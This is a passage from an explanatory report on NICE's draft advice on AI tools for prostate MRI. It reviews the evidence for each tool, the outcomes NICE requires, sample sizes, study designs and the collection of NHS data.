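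At that sensitivity, the combined assessment would have identified about 374 of the 380 cancers and missed about six. If the 18.9% refers to all 787 men, about 149 would have avoided a biopsy. The study is closer to NICE's question than a test of the software alone, because its results include the radiologist's opinion. But it was retrospective, so the avoided biopsies were hypothetical. Doctors deciding whether a real patient can skip a biopsy may be more cautious than the analysis assumed.

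None of the three countries was the UK, and almost half the men had significant cancer. A clinic where a smaller share of men had it would have more biopsies to avoid, but also more false alarms. The study came out about two weeks before NICE published the draft and nearly three months after the date set for the committee's first meeting, so the committee probably saw the data only if DeepHealth had submitted them earlier.

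**AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR (Siemens Healthineers)**
In the study of syngo.via Prostate MR, the other Siemens product, Hall also reported a sensitivity of 93.3% for scans scoring 3 or more, but a lower specificity than radiologists had without the software. If those results are right, the software would raise more false alarms, and a radiologist would have to overrule many of them to avoid extra biopsies. That Siemens makes both products isn't enough reason to apply these figures to AI-Rad Companion, but the study would be much stronger evidence if the two turned out to use the same algorithm.

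The York group's external assessment report is the place to look for studies of ProstatID, QP-Prostate, mdprostate and hProstate, because the protocol provided for tables of included studies and allowed makers to submit evidence. NICE's scope gives the limits that each maker places on its product, which affect how to read any such study.

| Tool | Where it runs | Main limits given in the scope |
|---|---|---|
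| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | Cloud or local | Faulty images, metal implants and non-standard scans affect performance |
| DeepHealth Prostate | Cloud | Image quality, other disease in the gland and earlier surgery or radiotherapy affect performance |
| ProstatID | Cloud or local | Not for men with metal hip replacements, a biopsy in the past 8 to 12 weeks or recent hormone treatment |
| Prostate Intelligence (Pi) | Cloud or local | Not for men with a biopsy in the past six weeks or substantial prostate treatment, or for scans outside PI-RADS protocols |
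| QP-Prostate | Cloud | Not for men whose implants spoil the images or whose treatment has changed how the prostate looks |
| mdprostate | Local | Not for prostates under 5 mL; hip implants and earlier surgery affect performance |
| hProstate | No information | No information |

If a study leaves out men with hip replacements, its accuracy figures apply only to the remaining, easier scans. That may be right for judging the product in its intended use, but a hospital still has to read the other scans without the software. Two tools with the same published sensitivity could therefore differ in value to a department with many older patients. The York group planned to record how many people each study excluded and why, and how often the software failed.

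### A large validation study, and what it can settle

SCARLET-1, one of the largest studies of prostate AI to date, was published in *Radiology* in October 2026. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes how researchers trained a system called PI-CAI-2B on 18,471 scans and tested it on 1,974 men from three earlier trials. PI-CAI-2B is not one of NICE's seven tools, but the study shows how much the same software's results can vary depending on where it is used and how performance is measured.

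| Trial that supplied the scans | Men | Setting | AUC | Men with no biopsy or follow-up to check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | Diagnosis, 11 countries | 86% | About 33% |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | Screening, Stockholm | 89% | About 67% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | Screening, London area | 84% | About 59% |

The last column comes from the study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025). Over half of the 1,974 men had no tissue result or later outcome that could show whether a reading was right. Radiologists had considered most of these men's scans clear. If the software flags one of these men, it may have found a cancer that the radiologists missed, but the records cannot confirm it. Counting him as healthy penalises the software for disagreeing with the radiologists, while leaving such men out gives a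 sample with too many cancers. Researchers who test a tool on past NHS scans face the same choice.

The researchers responded by changing the main question to whether the software agreed with the diagnosis made in routine care no more than five percentage points less often than a randomly chosen radiologist would. That diagnosis came from a pathologist if the man had a biopsy, and otherwise from at least two specialist radiologists who agreed.

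In the PRIME group, the software agreed with the routine diagnosis in 83% of cases, against 67.4% for radiologists. The comparison is indirect because, under the protocol, the radiologists' figure was an estimate based on an earlier experiment, not the score of the doctors who read the PRIME scans. In that experiment, 62 radiologists read 400 scans from the Netherlands and Norway. The researchers planned to adjust the estimate for differences such as how common cancer was in each group. For the men without a biopsy, agreement with the routine diagnosis also means agreement with other radiologists, who can be wrong.

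The researchers concluded that the software was comparable to routine readings, a more modest claim than the gap suggests. In the earlier PI-CAI study, its predecessor was statistically superior to the same 62 radiologists, but on more familiar scans, from centres in the Netherlands and Norway. The researchers said then that they had not confirmed whether it would do as well elsewhere, such as in clinics with poor images or non-standard scans. The two studies used different versions of the software and different measures, so the change doesn't prove that performance fell, but it does show why results from a few specialist centres are a poor guide to performance in a district hospital.

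The results from the two screening groups are the strongest reason for caution. The researchers set the software to a threshold with high specificity, which should limit false alarms. In Stockholm it found 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists had, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the London area it cut unnecessary biopsies by over 19% and found a similar number of significant cancers. The software's AUC was higher in Stockholm than in the other two groups. A hospital that chose software by its AUC and copied the threshold from a published study could get either result.

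Different settings may explain part of this. In Stockholm, men had an MRI after a blood test had suggested a higher risk, whereas in the London trial MRI was one of the first tests. Neither group matches the people NICE considered, who have suspected cancer and are not being screened. PRIME comes closest, although the men in it differ from those at any particular NHS hospital.

Like many retrospective studies, SCARLET-1 also excluded scans that missed part of the prostate or lacked necessary images. A working department cannot exclude those patients, and the software will fail or mislead on some of its scans. A test on complete scans is therefore likely to overstate how well the software performs in daily use. The researchers recommended that each site test such software on its own patients and keep monitoring it, because the mix of patients can change over time.

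Although the study was large, it cannot show whether radiologists would find more cancers with AI or simply order more biopsies, which is what NICE most wants to know. The researchers ran the software on scans from finished trials, so no radiologist saw its output before making a decision, and it did not change any patient's treatment.

### Why five and not seven

The committee saw promise in the tools but wanted to know more about how they perform in routine NHS practice. That does not explain why it recommended five tools and not the other two. pharmaphorum named the two that need more research but did not report why the committee treated them differently.

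The product details in NICE's scope do not explain why NICE accepted five of the tools and not the other two. NICE accepted DeepHealth Prostate and ProstatID even though the scope did not list them among the tools already in use in the NHS, so earlier NHS use was not essential. The type of scan does not explain the decision either. hProstate works without contrast images, but so does AI-Rad Companion, which was accepted, and mdprostate can work with or without them.

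Missing information might explain the advice on hProstate, because in March NICE had no details of its intended use, users or limits. It does not explain why mdprostate received the same advice, because mediaire had provided those details. The only detail in the scope that matches the division is where the tools run. All five accepted tools can run in the cloud, whereas mdprostate runs locally and NICE had no information on where hProstate runs. This is probably a coincidence, since a local installation can meet NICE's criteria as well as a cloud service can.

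NICE's advice does not rank the seven tools by accuracy. A research-only recommendation reflects uncertainty, so mdprostate could be as accurate as Pi and still receive one if its maker had less evidence to show. Ranking the tools would take a study that ran several of them on the same men's scans, with the same reference standard and radiologists of similar experience.

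## The evidence NICE requires

The five tools will need results in five areas, each compared with standard care, before they can be used routinely. When the draft came out, pharmaphorum listed these areas as accuracy in real-world settings, the number of biopsies, the time men wait for a biopsy and a diagnosis, radiologists' capacity and workflow, and patient outcomes.

These headings are broad, but the scope NICE issued in March 2026 gives a longer list of specific measures. The table sorts the main ones under the five headings. Its last two columns are inferred from the purpose of each measure and do not come from NICE.

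| Required outcome | Measures in the scope | Result in a tool's favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in routine practice | Accuracy for each man and each lesion; cancers found and missed | More significant cancers found without more false alarms, or fewer false alarms without more misses | More false alarms and no extra significant cancers, or more misses |
| Biopsies | Men who have a biopsy; tissue cores taken | Fewer biopsies, with at least as many significant cancers found | Extra biopsies that mostly find nothing or harmless cancer |
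| Waiting times | Time to report, all-clear, diagnosis and treatment | Men with significant cancer get a diagnosis sooner, and other men wait no longer | Reports arrive sooner but diagnoses do not |
| Radiologist capacity and workflow | Reading time; technical failures; repeat scans; staff time | Less staff time per scan at the same accuracy or better | Checking the software's marks takes up the time it saves |
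| Patient outcomes | Survival; complications; quality of life; patients' views | Fewer complications or better quality of life, with no loss of survival | More men harmed by tests or treatment they did not need |

### Thresholds and priorities

The scope sets no minimum sensitivity, reduction in biopsies or time saving, and pharmaphorum's account of the draft gives no thresholds either. NHS trusts have the 28-day target, but a trust can miss it for reasons unrelated to software. NICE's usual cost-per-QALY range would matter in a later assessment for routine use. It applies to a tool's costs and health effects together, so it does not set a threshold for any single outcome.

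A fixed threshold would be hard to choose. The same gain in accuracy might justify a cheap licence but not an expensive one, and a hospital whose radiologists already find almost every significant cancer has little to gain. But without a threshold, a maker can look at its results first and then argue that they are good enough. Makers could avoid suspicion of this by stating, before collecting data, how large an improvement they would consider worthwhile.

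pharmaphorum's list does not rank the five outcomes. NICE did rank the evidence in an earlier project on AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the consultation draft of that plan, NICE separated essential gaps in the evidence from other gaps. The committee could not make a positive recommendation unless the essential gaps were closed, while work on the others would only strengthen a company's case. The final version, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2026), has a section on essential evidence and no separate section for the rest.

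The colonoscopy project also suggests that accuracy for clinically significant cancer is most likely to be the evidence NICE considers essential, although one project does not bind the committee in another. In that project, the committee accepted that five programs increased the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. But it did not consider this enough, and wanted to know whether the software also increased detection of advanced adenomas and of sessile serrated lesions, which are flat polyps that are easy to overlook. The equivalent for prostate MRI would be evidence that the extra cancers found are clinically significant.

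### Accuracy in routine practice

Accuracy here means the accuracy of the radiologist using the software. In the scope, NICE asks for it both per patient and per lesion, and the two can differ. Suppose a man has a tumour on the left side of his prostate and the software marks a harmless patch on the right. The reading is correct per patient, because the man has cancer and the scan was flagged, but per lesion it counts as one missed tumour and one false alarm. A biopsy may then sample the wrong side.

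Existing studies leave the question open partly because few took place in ordinary clinics. Clinical experts advised NICE that there was little robust prospective evidence from a range of settings relevant to the UK. Small samples are another reason. Giganti and colleagues tested Pi on 252 men in PAIR-1, the software's validation study, and 31% of them, or about 78, had cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher. With 78 men with such cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which is too wide to show whether software has improved a radiologist's sensitivity by two or three points.

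Few studies compare the same task with and without AI. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, noting that AI assistance seemed promising but lacked large-scale observational evidence. Their study is part of the PI-CAI consortium's work, and NICE does not normally accept one product's results as evidence for another. In March 2026, a study at one centre in the United States was recruiting to compare a radiologist alone, a radiologist using AI-Rad Companion, and AI-Rad Companion alone. This is the right comparison for one of the five tools, but results from one centre there can provide little evidence about its use in a district general hospital in England.

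Experts told NICE that the software's accuracy might also drift after a hospital installs it, because of an update, a change in how the hospital takes its scans, or a bias that emerges in one group of patients. A good result from the first month is therefore weaker evidence than one sustained over the whole period.

### What a small improvement is worth

The following figures are illustrative. A hospital scans 1,000 men, 300 of whom have clinically significant cancer. Radiologists working alone have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. With AI, these rise to 93% and 65%. Every man whose scan is flagged has a biopsy, no one else does, and the biopsy finds any significant cancer.

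| Result for 1,000 men | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant cancers found | 270 | 279 | 9 more |
| Significant cancers missed | 30 | 21 | 9 fewer |
| Biopsies that find no significant cancer | 280 | 245 | 35 fewer |
| All biopsies | 550 | 524 | 26 fewer |

The software finds nine more cancers and spares 35 men a needless biopsy. Total biopsies fall by only 26, because the nine extra men with cancer now have a biopsy. A hospital that counted only biopsies would see a fall of about 5% and miss most of the benefit.

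### The problem of missed cancers

The example assumes that all 300 cancers are known. In a real clinic no one knows the full number, because men with low scores often have no biopsy, and a missed cancer then shows only on follow-up. This verification bias makes sensitivity look higher than it is.

Suppose that one in five of the men whose cancers the radiologist misses chooses to have a biopsy anyway. Without AI, biopsies then reveal six of the 30 missed cancers. The hospital's records show 276 significant cancers, and the radiologist appears to have found 270 of them, or 98%, although the true figure is 90%. With AI, biopsies reveal about four of the 21 missed cancers, so the radiologist appears to have found 279 out of 283, or just under 99%. The records therefore show an improvement of less than one percentage point, when the real improvement is three.

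The error in specificity is much smaller. Without AI, the 24 men with hidden cancers are counted with the 700 who have no significant cancer, which raises the apparent specificity from 60% to about 61%. Hospital records are therefore fairly reliable for counting false alarms but unreliable for counting missed cancers.

In PAIR-1, Giganti and colleagues assumed that men with a negative scan and no biopsy were free of significant cancer. About 90% of these men had a PSA density below 0.15, a low level, which makes the assumption more reasonable. But the assumption still favours the radiologists, because their scores had helped decide which men went without a biopsy, so the study could detect few of the cancers they missed.

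Long follow-up of men with low scores would reveal more of the missed cancers, but much of the follow-up would fall outside a two-year period. Researchers could instead have each scan read twice, once with AI and once without, and offer a biopsy to any man whom either reading flags. This would not reveal cancers that both readings missed, but it would show which reading found more, which is enough to compare them.

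The PARADIGM trial, led by researchers at University College London, does something similar. According to a trial record reproduced by Syfrah, the radiologist and the software assess each scan independently, and both results guide the biopsies. EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection* reported that 45 centres in 14 countries had expressed interest, with recruitment due to begin in early 2026. The main outcome is the proportion of men diagnosed with cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher. PARADIGM is designed to test whether AI is about as good as a radiologist, but NICE needs to know whether radiologists perform better with one of the five tools than without it.

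### How many men a study needs

Small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck. In the illustrative hospital, a study might give AI-assisted reading to one group of men and standard care to another, and then compare sensitivity. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of announcing one that does not exist (5% significance). A standard approximation gives the number of men with cancer needed in each group:

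n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.93, the formula gives about 1,350 men with significant cancer per group. Only 30% of the men scanned have significant cancer, so each group needs about 4,500 men, or 9,000 in all. Detecting the rise in specificity from 60% to 65% requires fewer men, about 1,470 without significant cancer per group, which means scanning about 2,100 per group.

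The figure of 4,500 depends on finding every cancer in both groups, which hospitals cannot do. Researchers could instead compare the number of significant cancers found per 1,000 men, which does not require knowing how many were missed. But they would then have to distinguish a rate of 270 per 1,000 from one of 279, which by the same formula would take about 38,600 men per group.

A study needs far fewer men if each scan is read both with and without AI than if it compares two separate groups. Separate groups differ by chance in how many difficult cancers they contain, and a study has to be large enough for those differences to even out. When the same scans are read both ways, the difficult cancers are the same in both sets of readings, and only the men whose two readings disagree affect the comparison.

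Suppose that, among the 300 men with cancer, the radiologist finds 15 cancers only with AI and six only without it, a net gain of nine. A study with that pattern would need about 610 men with significant cancer, so it would have to scan around 2,030 men instead of 9,000. The reduction depends on how often the readings with and without AI disagree. If they disagreed on 10% of the men with cancer rather than 7%, with the same net gain, the study would have to scan about 2,900 men.

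The NHS pilot of Pi is planned to include around 10,000 scans, according to Health Tech World. If 30% of the men scanned had significant cancer, the pilot would include about 3,000 men with significant cancer, slightly more than the 2,700 needed to compare sensitivity between two separate groups. That comparison would be possible only if about half the scans were read without AI and the researchers could find nearly all the missed cancers. A single hospital scanning 1,000 men a year could not conclusively compare sensitivity within two years unless it read the same scans with and without AI, and even then it would have barely enough men with significant cancer.

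### Evidence for particular groups and hospitals

A study large enough for men overall may be far too small for some groups of men. If one in 20 of the 4,500 men in the AI-assisted group were Black, there would be 225 Black men, about 68 of them with significant cancer, assuming the 30% share holds. A sensitivity of 90% in those 68 men would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the study could miss a serious drop in performance. Makers would have to recruit more Black men or combine results from several studies.

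The groups in question are not rare exceptions. NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026), written at the scoping stage, asks the committee to consider whether results apply to people who may be under-represented in the data used to train the software. Together with the scope, it gives reasons to look separately at several groups:

- Men from Black African or Caribbean backgrounds have a higher risk of prostate cancer and are more likely to get a diagnosis at a younger age. A tool that missed more cancers in these men would add to an existing inequality.
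- Men aged 40 or below rarely have prostate MRI, so a developer may have had few of their scans to learn from.
- Men with a family history or a genetic predisposition are more likely to have cancer. Even if sensitivity and specificity were the same, a flag would be more likely to be right in these men and an all-clear more likely to be wrong.
- Men with unusual anatomy, metal in the pelvis, earlier pelvic treatment, a very enlarged prostate or prostatitis (an inflamed prostate) may have scans that look unlike most others. Experts told NICE that the software might work less well for them.

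Some of these patients will be missing from the results because a product's instructions exclude them. For example, the instructions for ProstatID rule out anyone who has taken anti-androgens, drugs that block the effects of testosterone, within the past six months. Trans women can develop prostate cancer, and some take these drugs.

NICE can respond to such gaps by narrowing its advice. Its colonoscopy guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), lists six tools for people without diagnosed inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. If a prostate tool had good results overall but poor results in one group, NICE could similarly exclude that group from its recommendation. This would protect those men from a tool that works poorly for them, but they would still face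 whatever delays and inconsistencies it was meant to reduce.

Differences between hospitals matter, as well as those between patients. NICE's scope covers specialist centres, district general hospitals and community diagnostic centres, and lists the scanner's field strength, age and manufacturer as factors to consider. Smaller regional centres may offer only biparametric MRI, so results from multiparametric scans may not apply to them.

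The committee saw the most potential for the tools in places without specialist expertise, but according to the equality assessment, scan quality may be lower there. Poor scans make the software more likely to give bad advice, which could cancel out what less experienced radiologists gain from a second opinion. Studies in leading urology centres cannot show which effect is stronger. To support the committee's hope, a maker would need to show that accuracy improves when general radiologists use its tool on their own hospital's scans. If only specialists improved, the main argument for the tools would be much weaker.

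pharmaphorum's list of the five required outcomes has no separate item for differences between groups. If the final plan does not ask for results by group, a maker could meet all five requirements with averages.

### The number of biopsies

NICE's scope includes both the number of people who have a biopsy and the number of tissue cores taken. These counts have to be read alongside the number of significant cancers found, because software could reduce biopsies by missing cancers or increase them by finding cancers that the radiologist would have overlooked. In the illustrative hospital, 49% of biopsies find significant cancer without AI and 53% with it.

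Most of the existing evidence concerns biopsies that men could have avoided in theory. A DeepHealth study in *European Radiology*, covered by Imaging Technology News, looked at helping clinicians when the MRI result is uncertain. Software has most room to change a decision in these cases, but the study was retrospective. *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency*, a retrospective study from several centres, also found a better balance of benefit to harm in biopsy decisions. At one setting, the software missed four cancers of Grade Group 2 or higher. The study concluded that the software would need prospective testing in clinical practice before hospitals used it.

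The decision to biopsy depends on more than the MRI score, because patients have a say and some clinicians may overstate the risk when they are unsure. A confident all-clear from the software might make those clinicians less likely to overstate it. But the software might also give them a new reason to biopsy by marking a doubtful area they would otherwise have ignored. The only way to find out how it affects biopsy decisions is to count what doctors and patients decide when they have its result.

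A false alarm can also lead to more than one biopsy, because specialists may decide to repeat a biopsy that finds no cancer. A study that counted only the first biopsy would therefore underestimate the hospital's costs and the burden on the patient.

### Waiting times

The scope includes the time to a radiology report, to ruling out cancer, to diagnosis and to the start of treatment. These times need to be compared with those under standard care, either in similar hospitals or in the same hospital before it used the software. Studies of stored scans cannot measure the software's effect on waits, because the patients' waits were over before the software ran.

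Time to diagnosis is harder to shorten than time to a report, because a faster report does not free up a biopsy appointment. The tools are more likely to shorten it where the hospital can act on a result at once, as in a one-stop clinic. For these clinics, the national timetable allows seven days from GP referral to complete the scan and any biopsy.

An average wait could also hide a harmful effect of triage. Moving one man to the front of the queue moves others back. If the software ranks the scans correctly, the men who wait longer mostly have healthy prostates. But a man with a dangerous cancer that the software rates as low risk would wait longer than he would now. Results should therefore include both the average wait for everyone and the waits of men who turned out to have significant cancer, including the longest.

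The plans for the Pi pilot show how hard it will be to attribute any improvement to the software. Digital Health reported hopes of speeding up diagnosis by up to a month. But the "one-day diagnostics" service at Leeds changes the appointments as well as adding the software, and a hospital that offered same-day scans and biopsies without AI might save much of the same time. The pilot would count in Pi's favour only if it saved more time than the new appointments would alone.

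### Radiologists' capacity and workflow

The most direct measure of capacity is the time a radiologist takes to read and report a scan. Software that outlines the prostate automatically should save some of that time, but the radiologist has to check and dismiss each false mark, and handle without the software any scan it fails to process. The useful figure is therefore the net time saved across all scans, including the failures.

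Speed and accuracy have to be measured in the same study. A radiologist may finish sooner because the software has done the tedious measuring, which is a benefit, or because the radiologist has stopped looking closely at areas the software left unmarked. Reading times alone can't distinguish between the two. A shorter reading time counts in a tool's favour only if radiologists using it remain accurate, particularly on cancers that the software misses.

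Experts told NICE that people need time to learn to use these tools well. A tool may therefore seem slower in the first weeks than it will be later. If only enthusiasts are measured using it, it may seem faster than it would be in most departments. The scope also covers whether a radiologist's experience affects accuracy and reading time.

Some of the possible savings arise outside the radiology department, because clearer reports could prevent extra calls to the radiologist and unnecessary meetings of specialists. But many departments struggle to meet minimum IT requirements. Experts thought heat maps and risk scores were most useful inside the hospital's own image archive. A radiologist who had to open a separate program for each patient could lose the time the software was supposed to save, so results from a hospital with modern systems may not hold in one without them.

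### Patient outcomes, and Rajan's objection

All the measures described so far could improve without anyone living longer or feeling better. Prabhakar Rajan, the professor of urology quoted earlier, made this point to the Science Media Centre. His declared interests include a company he founded and payments from several medical firms, but none of the makers of the seven tools.

Rajan's objection matters because a cancer that only the software finds may not resemble the cancers that doctors already treat successfully. It may be smaller, less aggressive or harder to see, and the man may gain less from treatment. But doctors have good reason to think that finding a dangerous cancer early helps, since survival is much better at the earliest stage than at the latest. If AI-assisted reading finds more cancers of the same grade and size as those radiologists now find, it is reasonable to expect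 better outcomes. Recording the grade of each cancer at diagnosis, as requested in the scope, would help to test whether it does.

AI could reduce or increase overdiagnosis, depending on how it changes specificity. If a quarter of the illustrative hospital's biopsies that find no significant cancer detect a harmless cancer instead, 70 men would receive such a diagnosis without AI and 61 with it. Nine fewer men would face the worry and possibly the treatment. But if specificity fell by five points with the software, the number would rise from 70 to nearly 79. The scope therefore counts clinically insignificant cancers as well as significant ones.

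The committee will learn little from survival data during the two-year evidence generation period. If earlier treatment eventually saved the lives of one in ten of the extra men whose cancers the software found, it would save about one life for every 1,000 men scanned, and only after many years. Biopsy complications, such as infection, appear sooner, usually within weeks, and researchers can ask men about their quality of life and their experience of the tests during the two years.

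These shorter-term outcomes matter to patients. According to the scope, waiting for a result can cause anxiety and depression, many people dread a prostate biopsy, and a bad experience of one can deter men from further tests. Some patients also worry about the privacy of their data. A tool that spared men biopsies and gave them an answer sooner would help them even if it did not change survival.

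In a response to the draft quoted by Healthcare Today, Amy Rylance of Prostate Cancer UK said that men without cancer would be less stressed if they got the all-clear sooner, and that the proposal meant men "can get a faster and more accurate diagnosis". The required evidence is meant to establish whether that is so, and Rajan's statement describes what supporters still have to prove.

NICE's list largely meets his objection. He asked whether the tools reliably detect significant cancers, reduce unnecessary biopsies and overdiagnosis, make the whole diagnostic process more efficient and bring meaningful benefits to patients. The five outcomes cover nearly all of this, and the scope's separate count of insignificant cancers covers overdiagnosis. He also asked whether the tools work equitably across patient groups and NHS settings, and the list reported in the press is weakest on this question.

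A maker could meet a requirement to report patient outcomes with only a survey showing that patients were satisfied, leaving the committee to estimate everything else from accuracy figures. A stronger study would follow each man from the scan through any biopsy and treatment, in hospitals with and without the software, and record what happened to the men the software cleared as well as those it flagged.

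## How the data are to be collected, and by whom

NICE gives the job of producing the evidence to the companies that make the tools, although only the NHS holds the records needed to follow each man from his scan through to treatment. In its final plan for the colonoscopy software, NICE made the companies responsible for ensuring that data collection and analysis take place, and it used nearly the same words in a draft plan for software that detects spinal fractures. The prostate tools come under the same HealthTech rules, which also put the duty on companies.

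### Who does what, and who pays

The colonoscopy documents give the fullest picture of how the work is divided.

| Body | Main duties | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Arrange studies and data-sharing agreements, analyse the results and submit them to NICE | They organise the funding for the evidence |
| Hospitals | Use the tool within NICE's terms and supply records if they are study sites | The tool itself, from core NHS funding |
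| NHS England | Gives guidance on commissioning and procurement | Projects it chooses to fund, such as the Pi pilot |
| NICE | Identifies the gaps, checks progress and reviews the results | No duty to fund the studies |

NHS staff scan the patients, take the biopsies and write the reports, and any analysis depends on their records. A hospital that starts using QP-Prostate will produce these records, but to turn them into evidence, someone still has to choose a comparison, trace the biopsy results and work out whether the software made a difference.

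The makers are responsible for arranging the funding, but they need not provide all of it themselves. They could apply for a research grant or share the cost with a university. Public bodies have also funded this kind of work. In June 2023 the Department of Health and Social Care announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics, partly for software that analyses chest X-rays. The winning NHS trusts were to evaluate the software while using it, to help fill gaps that NICE had identified. The department's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced another investment in AI, intended to modernise the NHS and reduce waiting times. Such funding produces evidence only if it covers research staff and data as well as licences.

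Some of the work is hard to shift away from the NHS. In the illustrative hospital used earlier, a study in which radiologists read each scan both with and without AI needed about 2,030 scans. If the extra reading takes ten minutes per scan, it adds about 338 hours of radiologist time, or nine working weeks. A company could afford the cost, about £40,600 at the £120 an hour assumed before, but the NHS is short of radiologists. In its draft colonoscopy plan, NICE told companies to use dedicated research staff, with incentives, to reduce the burden on everyone else. A research nurse could trace biopsy results, but the second reading would still need a radiologist.

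The companies also have a conflict of interest, since one that finds that its product performs poorly may lose its NHS market. NICE reviews what the companies submit, which protects against poor analysis but less well against disappointing studies going unpublished. A company could address this concern by registering its study publicly before the first scan and having an outside group analyse the data.

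### Study designs and their biases

NICE's plans suggest an approach and leave the detailed protocol to the company. In both the colonoscopy and spinal fracture plans, NICE prefers well-conducted randomised trials for comparing the effects of treatments, but will consider other designs. The draft colonoscopy plan also proposed a diagnostic accuracy study and a comparison with patients seen before the software was introduced. The table applies these designs to prostate MRI and adds two other possible designs. The biases in the table are general ones and do not come from NICE.

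| Design | What researchers compare | Main bias | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | AI-assisted reading and standard care, assigned by chance | Radiologists may apply what the software has taught them to scans in the standard-care group | Biopsies, waiting times, patient outcomes |
| Before and after | The same hospital before and after it adopts the tool | Other changes during the same period | Waiting times, workflow |
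| With and without | Hospitals that use the tool and hospitals that do not | Hospitals that buy AI may already differ from the rest | Waiting times, biopsies |
| Two-step reading | One radiologist's scores before and after seeing the software's output | A second look may help even without AI | Accuracy |
| Stored scans | The software's result and the original report | No radiologist responds to the software | Accuracy for triage |

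A trial can assign scans, patients or whole hospitals to use the software or not. Assigning scans is simplest, but the same radiologists then read both groups. After a few months with the software, they may look harder at the parts of the prostate where it often finds tumours, even when reading without it. That would improve standard care and lead the trial to understate the software's value. Assigning whole hospitals avoids this problem but requires many more hospitals. A stepped-wedge trial is a compromise in which every hospital adopts the software, in an order drawn by lot, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This may suit hospitals that would refuse to join a study in which they might never get the software.

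**Before and after.** Suppose the typical wait for a report falls from nine days to six after a hospital installs Pi. The software seems to have saved three days. But a similar hospital without AI also improved, from nine days to seven, because both had hired more radiologists. The better estimate of the software's effect is the difference between the two changes:

(9 − 6) − (9 − 7) = 1 day

Even that comparison is valid only if the two hospitals would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Historical comparisons are convenient because the old data already exist, and NICE proposed one for colonoscopy to find out whether AI changes how doctors manage patients and how many later develop bowel cancer. For prostate MRI, adding a comparison hospital would make a historical comparison much more convincing.

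Comparing hospitals with and without AI has a different problem, because those that buy the software early may also have newer scanners, better computers and a radiologist who is keen on AI. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but a radiologist's enthusiasm is hard to measure.

The number of scans in such a study can also overstate how much information it provides. Men at one hospital share its scanners and radiologists, so their results tend to be similar. When each hospital either has the software or does not, statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of scans by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scans per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between hospitals. With 10,000 scans spread evenly over 15 hospitals and a ρ of 0.02, the study provides about as much information as 700 independent scans.

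In two-step reading, the radiologist scores the scan, locks the score, opens the software's output and then scores the scan again. A radiologist who knows the software will help may take less care over the first score, and a second look at a difficult scan can catch a mistake with or without software. Radiologists could therefore rescore some scans without AI, to show how much of the gain comes from looking twice. The design also distorts reading times, because radiologists don't work this way in ordinary clinics.

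Deciding who has a biopsy is also difficult. Suppose that in 1,000 men the radiologist raises 25 scores to 3 or more because of the software's output, and lowers 15 scores below 3. If doctors act on the final score, most of the 25 will have a biopsy and many of the 15 will not. The researchers would then learn much more about the cancers the software helped to find than about those it led the radiologist to dismiss. They could solve this by offering a biopsy to all 40, but then the software could not spare anyone a biopsy during the study, and any reduction would remain hypothetical. A maker that wants firm evidence on both accuracy and the number of biopsies will probably need two studies.

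Running the software on stored scans is the cheapest option. The draft colonoscopy plan proposed a study of this kind, FORE AI, which would run a program called CADDIE on recorded examinations of people in an existing trial and compare its accuracy with that of doctors using it live. The researchers would then follow people for three years and use cancer registries to check on those who had returned to routine screening.

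FORE AI also shows that rival makers may not have to prove everything separately. It tested one program, but the committee thought that evidence on whether finding more growths with AI goes along with less bowel cancer later would probably apply to five other programs. The answer depends more on the disease than on the brand of software. For prostate MRI, the equivalent question is whether men benefit from treatment of the additional cancers that AI-assisted reading finds. The five makers could reasonably jointly pay for one long study of that question, while each tested the accuracy of its own product.

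### What makes routine data acceptable

Most of these designs can use real-world evidence, which comes from data recorded in routine care. In its framework for planning, carrying out and reporting such studies, NICE asks where the data came from, whether they are accurate and complete, and whether they suit the question. For non-randomised comparisons, it advises researchers to describe the trial they would ideally have run and to imitate it as closely as they can.

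For prostate MRI, that means including only men having their first scan, with no previous biopsy, and starting follow-up at the same point for everyone. It also means counting every man scanned after the hospital adopted the tool, even if the software failed on his scan. Otherwise the researchers would remove difficult scans from the AI group but not from the standard-care group.

In the draft colonoscopy plan, NICE referred companies to the framework and advised them to fix the protocol in advance and check the data for errors and inconsistencies. NICE also considered it effective for one central point to monitor the data and follow up on them. That would be harder for five makers working through separate hospital networks than for one coordinated project. The makers could at least agree on common definitions of a flagged scan, a significant cancer and a completed diagnosis, so that NICE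 could compare their results.

### One scan through the records

Suppose a 71-year-old man has his scan on a Monday at a hospital that uses QP-Prostate. The images go to the archive and then to the cloud software, which returns its marks. On Wednesday a radiologist scores the scan 4. A biopsy the following week finds Grade Group 2 cancer, and a doctor tells him the result. By then, data about him have been recorded in at least five places, each for a different purpose.

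| Record | What it holds | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging archive | The images, and the software's marks if the hospital saves them | The radiologist's opinion before seeing the marks |
| Radiology information system | Dates and the written report | Often a standard format for the score and the lesion's position |
| Pathology system | The biopsy result and grade | Men who had no biopsy |
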